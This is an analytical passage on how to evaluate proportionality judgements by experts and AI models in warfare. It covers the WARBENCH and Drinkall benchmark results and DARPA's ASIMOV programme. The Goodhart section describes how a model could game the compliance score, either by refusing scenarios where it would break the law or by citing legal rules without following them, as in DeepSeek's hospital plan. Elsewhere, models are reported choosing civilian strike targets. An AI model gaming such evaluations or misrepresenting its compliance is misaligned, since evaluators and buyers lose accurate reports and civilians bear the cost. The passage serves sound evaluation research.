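An earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), helps to explain the disagreement. In 2013, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics whether a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza was proportional. Each person read one of 16 versions of the plan, which combined four goals with four levels of risk to other people's rights.

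Changing the goal from punishment to prevention raised the probability of approval by 20 percentage points, and moving the targeted car out of an urban area raised it by about 24. Some facts that should have mattered, including how severe the prevented attack would have been, had no measurable effect, although the wording or the sample size may explain this.

Respondents' politics mattered at least as much. After adjustment for other differences, the probability of approval was 90.9 per cent for hawks, 78.1 per cent for people in the centre and 52.1 per cent for doves. Changing the facts seemed to affect approval by similar amounts among hawks and doves, so they agreed on what makes an attack better or worse but differed in how readily they approved one. The researchers could assign facts at random but not political views, so something correlated with those views might explain the gap. The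 survey also covered only Israel, and a subject on which Israelis have strong opinions.

The lawyers had to answer four separate questions, about the plan's goal, its effectiveness, any less harmful alternative and the final balance. Requiring a yes to all four made approval less likely but did not reduce the influence of politics. This suggests that splitting proportionality into steps may not produce neutral answers.

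The pattern extends to lay people and to the United States. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports on six studies of the Israeli and American public by Julia Elad-Strenger, Daniel Statman and Thomas Kessler. Right-leaning participants accepted more unintended civilian deaths than left-leaning ones, even when the countries were fictional and participants imagined themselves as neutral observers. In one experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed their political allies thought, but the participants' own limits stayed the same. Participants gave moral opinions, not legal judgements, but the results suggest that the differences come from values that more information would not change.

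Whoever recruits the experts therefore influences which answers count as correct. At the Israeli lawyers' approval rates, a panel of eight hawks and two doves would approve about 83 per cent of such plans on average, and a panel of two hawks and eight doves about 60 per cent.

Answers taken from past investigations have a different weakness, because investigators know how the attack turned out, although the law requires them to consider only what the attacker could have known. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, designed an experiment to test whether lay people, legal experts and people with field experience can disregard the outcome. Testers who write their own scenarios can avoid this problem by leaving the outcome out.

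### Agreement beyond chance

A percentage of matching answers can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two military lawyers judge the same 100 imagined strikes.

| | B: proportionate | B: excessive |
|---|---|---|
| A: proportionate | 70 | 10 |
| A: excessive | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 strikes. But each approves 80 per cent of them, so if they had ignored the facts and handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both have approved about 64 strikes and both rejected about 4. They would have agreed on 68 by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

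κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure reflects real disagreement, since the lawyers agreed on only 10 of the 30 strikes that at least one of them called excessive.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the lawyers had each rejected half the strikes and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and κ would have been 0.6. Testers should therefore publish the whole table. They should also find out why the lawyers disagreed, because kappa is the same whether one lawyer misread the scenario or values civilian lives more highly than the other does.

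Suppose testers mark a machine against lawyer A's answers. A program that approved every strike would score 80 per cent, the same as lawyer B, though its kappa would be 0. A much better program might match A on 95 strikes and B on between 75 and 85, so its high score would mainly show that it had learned to imitate A. A majority vote among three lawyers would produce a single answer for every strike, but it would record a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous verdict.

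### WARBENCH

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to score language models on the law of war. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and discarded scenarios that models seemed to remember. In each scenario, the model acts as a commander and writes a plan. The researchers tested nine models in January and February 2026.

Three military law experts turned the legal principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist compares expected military advantage with anticipated civilian harm, using past cases. Three language models then applied the checklists to the plans, and a majority vote decided whether each plan complied. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model respected when it could have broken them.

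| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop, so they are the closest to what might fit in a munition. They often approved direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Compressing them to run faster made them worse, and Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent in its most compressed form. The large models' mistakes were mostly subtler, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several competing goals.

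Across all the models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent, restricted weapons 11 per cent and other violations 5 per cent. Experts are most likely to dispute the correct answer on disproportionate force, the largest group. Three experts are also a very small panel, given how much the answers of hundreds differed in the earlier study. Li and colleagues do not report how often their human experts agreed with one another.

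On 27 scenarios, five candidate automated judges using the checklists matched the experts' consensus 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent when they used their own legal judgement. The checklists clearly made the marking more uniform. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 27 plans contained a violation, and that the judges using the checklists missed about one violation in six and wrongly condemned about one lawful plan in sixteen. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, the three small models' scores would be too high, because their plans contain many violations and the judges would miss some of them. The six large models' scores would be too low, because the judges would wrongly condemn more of their plans than they would wrongly pass. Twenty-seven plans are too few to establish the size of either effect.

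Pairs of judges agreed 87 per cent of the time. In a sample where about half the plans break the law, chance agreement is about 50 per cent and κ is about 0.74, which is fairly good. If the judges found violations in a tenth of a stronger model's plans, the same 87 per cent agreement would give a κ of only 0.28. All three judges in the main test were also among the nine models under test, so each helped to score its own plans, a problem that the majority vote limits but does not remove.

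A very high score would show that a model usually writes plans that satisfy the experts' checklist when the scenario describes the hospital, but not that it could find the hospital through a munition's sensors. Even with no violations in 136 independent scenarios, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.2 per cent, by the rule of three. The scenarios also gave the models unusually full information. When the team deleted 60 per cent of the sentences, the tactical quality of Claude's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models with less information tended to simplify the problem, for instance by comparing troop numbers, rather than become more cautious or ask for clarification.

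### Red Lines and Grey Zones

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) avoided scoring proportionality. He ran 90 simulated crises with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six imaginary nations for 14 turns, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from messages to air strikes.

Drinkall sorted the possible strikes in advance by type of target. Five were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians and the armed forces. His civilian and dual-use target rates are the average number of strikes per simulation on each of those two types.

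| | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |

Every model chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so most often, in about 1.4 per cent of its choices, with up to 252 choices in each simulation. That rate is low, but a commander who deliberately bombed a hospital once in a campaign would still be a war criminal. Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 differed significantly in civilian strikes in statistical tests, while GPT-4o was not clearly different from either. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

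Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, the average death toll of three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests that a single-question test could miss behaviour that appears only as a crisis develops.

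The civilian label is the most defensible part of the study, because hardly anyone thinks a refugee camp is a lawful target. The dual-use label does not settle whether a strike is lawful, since some strikes on bridges are. Drinkall does not claim that his benchmark contains objectively correct answers. The casualty figures ignore the time of day and the number of people nearby, so he uses them only to compare models.

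Military targets, including a surface-to-air missile site, have no casualty figure. If a model bombed the launcher under the apartment block, the thirty dead residents would not count in any of Drinkall's measures. A model with perfect results would therefore have avoided obviously civilian targets without showing that it could judge proportionality. Poor results also need careful interpretation, because half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison.

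### ASIMOV

The most ambitious attempt is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to measure "objectively and quantitatively" how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy would be, and how ready a system is to perform in it.

DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values into parts, find ways to test each part and quantify the results, and build a prototype evaluation system. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. One went to a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). In May 2025, the simulation company Duality AI (2025) announced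 that it had joined two of the other teams, led by CoVar and Kitware.

These announcements describe plans and partners but give no scores for any weapon. Keller writes in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme lasts 24 months, so final results may not come before the end of 2026. The correct answers are supposed to reflect American military values, but that standard doesn't settle whose view prevails when American officers disagree.

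Keller compares the planned framework to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is. The comparison is optimistic because engineers can usually agree on facts such as whether a prototype has flown, while officers may disagree about whether it was right to let a weapon strike.

The plan to measure difficulty could be more useful than the plan to measure readiness, and expert disagreement could be the measure. If nineteen out of twenty officers agree on whether to attack a missile over the open sea, the task is easy by that measure, and a machine's score on it is meaningful. If they split eleven to nine over a launcher in a village, a high score means very little, but the split is a good reason to keep a person in charge.

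### Two readings of disagreement

Supporters of automation can argue from the expert studies that if competent people disagree this much, a machine could hardly do worse, and it would at least treat identical cases alike. A family living near a launcher has a fair complaint if its survival depends on how willing the person on duty is to use force.

Critics can answer that a machine has to be consistent with something, and that the studies found no single answer for it to match. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by the 2020 study's researchers on what their results imply, leans towards this view. It argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character more than on rules or results. A munition has no character to assess, so this approach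 would direct attention to the people who set it up and launched it.

Consistent software would be an improvement on an officer who approves a strike on Monday and rejects an identical one on Friday because of tiredness. But the experiments mainly found differences between people with different values. Software could remove those differences only by applying somebody's values every time, and it would be perfectly consistent even if it used the most permissive officer's limit of 40 deaths.

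Critics can also read too much into disagreement. Doctors often disagree about a diagnosis that a later biopsy settles, so disagreement alone does not prove that there is no right answer. No later test can settle a judgement about proportionality, but some answers are still plainly wrong. Officers who disagree about whether seven deaths would be proportionate can all agree that fifty would be excessive. The evidence best fits a range of reasonable answers with no precise limits. A test can legitimately fail a machine whose answers fall well outside that range, but there is no good basis for ranking two machines whose answers fall within it.

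The disagreement also weakens the argument that proportionality should be left to human commanders because they get it right. But when a human decides, someone has still considered the particular attack and can be held accountable for it.

### Violations, process and weighing

Much of the confusion about scoring comes from combining three different things in one number. Clear violations are the easiest of the three to score. Testers can show the same cases to a large and politically varied panel of experts and keep only those in which nearly everyone agrees that an attack would be unlawful, such as bombing a working hospital to kill one low-ranking soldier. A machine that fails such cases should not choose targets, but passing is only a minimum, because the test leaves out every case that divided the experts.

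Testers can score the quality of the process separately. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, responded to the 2020 study by proposing that the principle focus on what an army does before the decision to attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. For the munition, testers could check whether the estimate of residents was current, whether a smaller warhead was available, whether the link worked and whether the software chose the least harmful angle. Most of these questions have factual answers, so this kind of scoring suits precautions.

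An article on the legal website Just Security argues that a commander who tries but fails to verify that an attack would be proportionate seems obliged not to attack. Testers could apply this to a munition by deleting the population figures from a scenario and seeing whether it still attacks. But a commander might follow a good process, checking every fact and considering every alternative, and still make a bad decision, such as accepting thirty civilian deaths to destroy a lorry.

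Testers cannot score the weighing of a goal against harm for accuracy, except at the extremes, but they can check whether it is coherent. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and his co-authors required that approval should never fall when the goal became more worthwhile or the harm smaller, and the same check works on a machine. Irrelevant details, such as the region, should not change the judgement either. Drinkall moved his crisis scenario between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and found that LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 made more dual-use strikes in some regions than in others.

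Coherence tests can reveal bad judgement, but software might pass them all and still judge badly, for example by always accepting up to 600 deaths in an attack on a launcher. Testers should therefore also report the exchange rate between deaths and military advantage that they infer from a machine's choices, without setting a pass mark for it.

### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. A score is useful at first because it usually correlates with what the testers care about. Once contracts depend on the score, developers look for ways to raise it, and some of the easiest have nothing to do with obeying the law.

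WARBENCH calculates compliance only on the scenarios that a model answers, so a model can raise its score by refusing scenarios in which it would break the law. Suppose a model answers all 136 scenarios, each with one opportunity for a violation, and breaks the law in 20. Its score is 85.3 per cent. If its developers teach it to refuse the 20 hardest scenarios, which contain 15 of the violations, its score rises to 95.7 per cent although its judgement has not improved. Refusing might be the right behaviour for a munition, but a buyer who saw only the score would not know how often the model refused.

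A model can also learn to score well by mentioning legal constraints without following them, because WARBENCH separately scores how many of the relevant constraints it mentions. One scenario places rebels in a tall building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a plan that discussed distinction, proportionality and precautions, and forbade tanks to fire explosive shells at the building. But the plan also ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that this could set off fuel and ammunition beside the hospital.

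Nobody had trained that model to pass WARBENCH, and mentioning the law can help. When five models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But training on the score would risk rewarding models for writing the legal paragraph whether or not the plan followed it.

People can also distort the score. If an army allows the munition to strike only when the software calculates fewer than one expected civilian death, officers who want more strikes have a reason to choose low population figures. More people would then die, but the recorded compliance would still be perfect.

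Testers can make this harder by keeping the scenarios secret, replacing them often, counting refusals and having people read a sample of the plans. They can also compare the score with something the developers did not train for. For a classifier, that could be fresh recordings from a new valley, and for clear violations and process, an independent investigation of real strikes. For the weighing, the only available comparison is with another panel of experts, who may disagree with the first.
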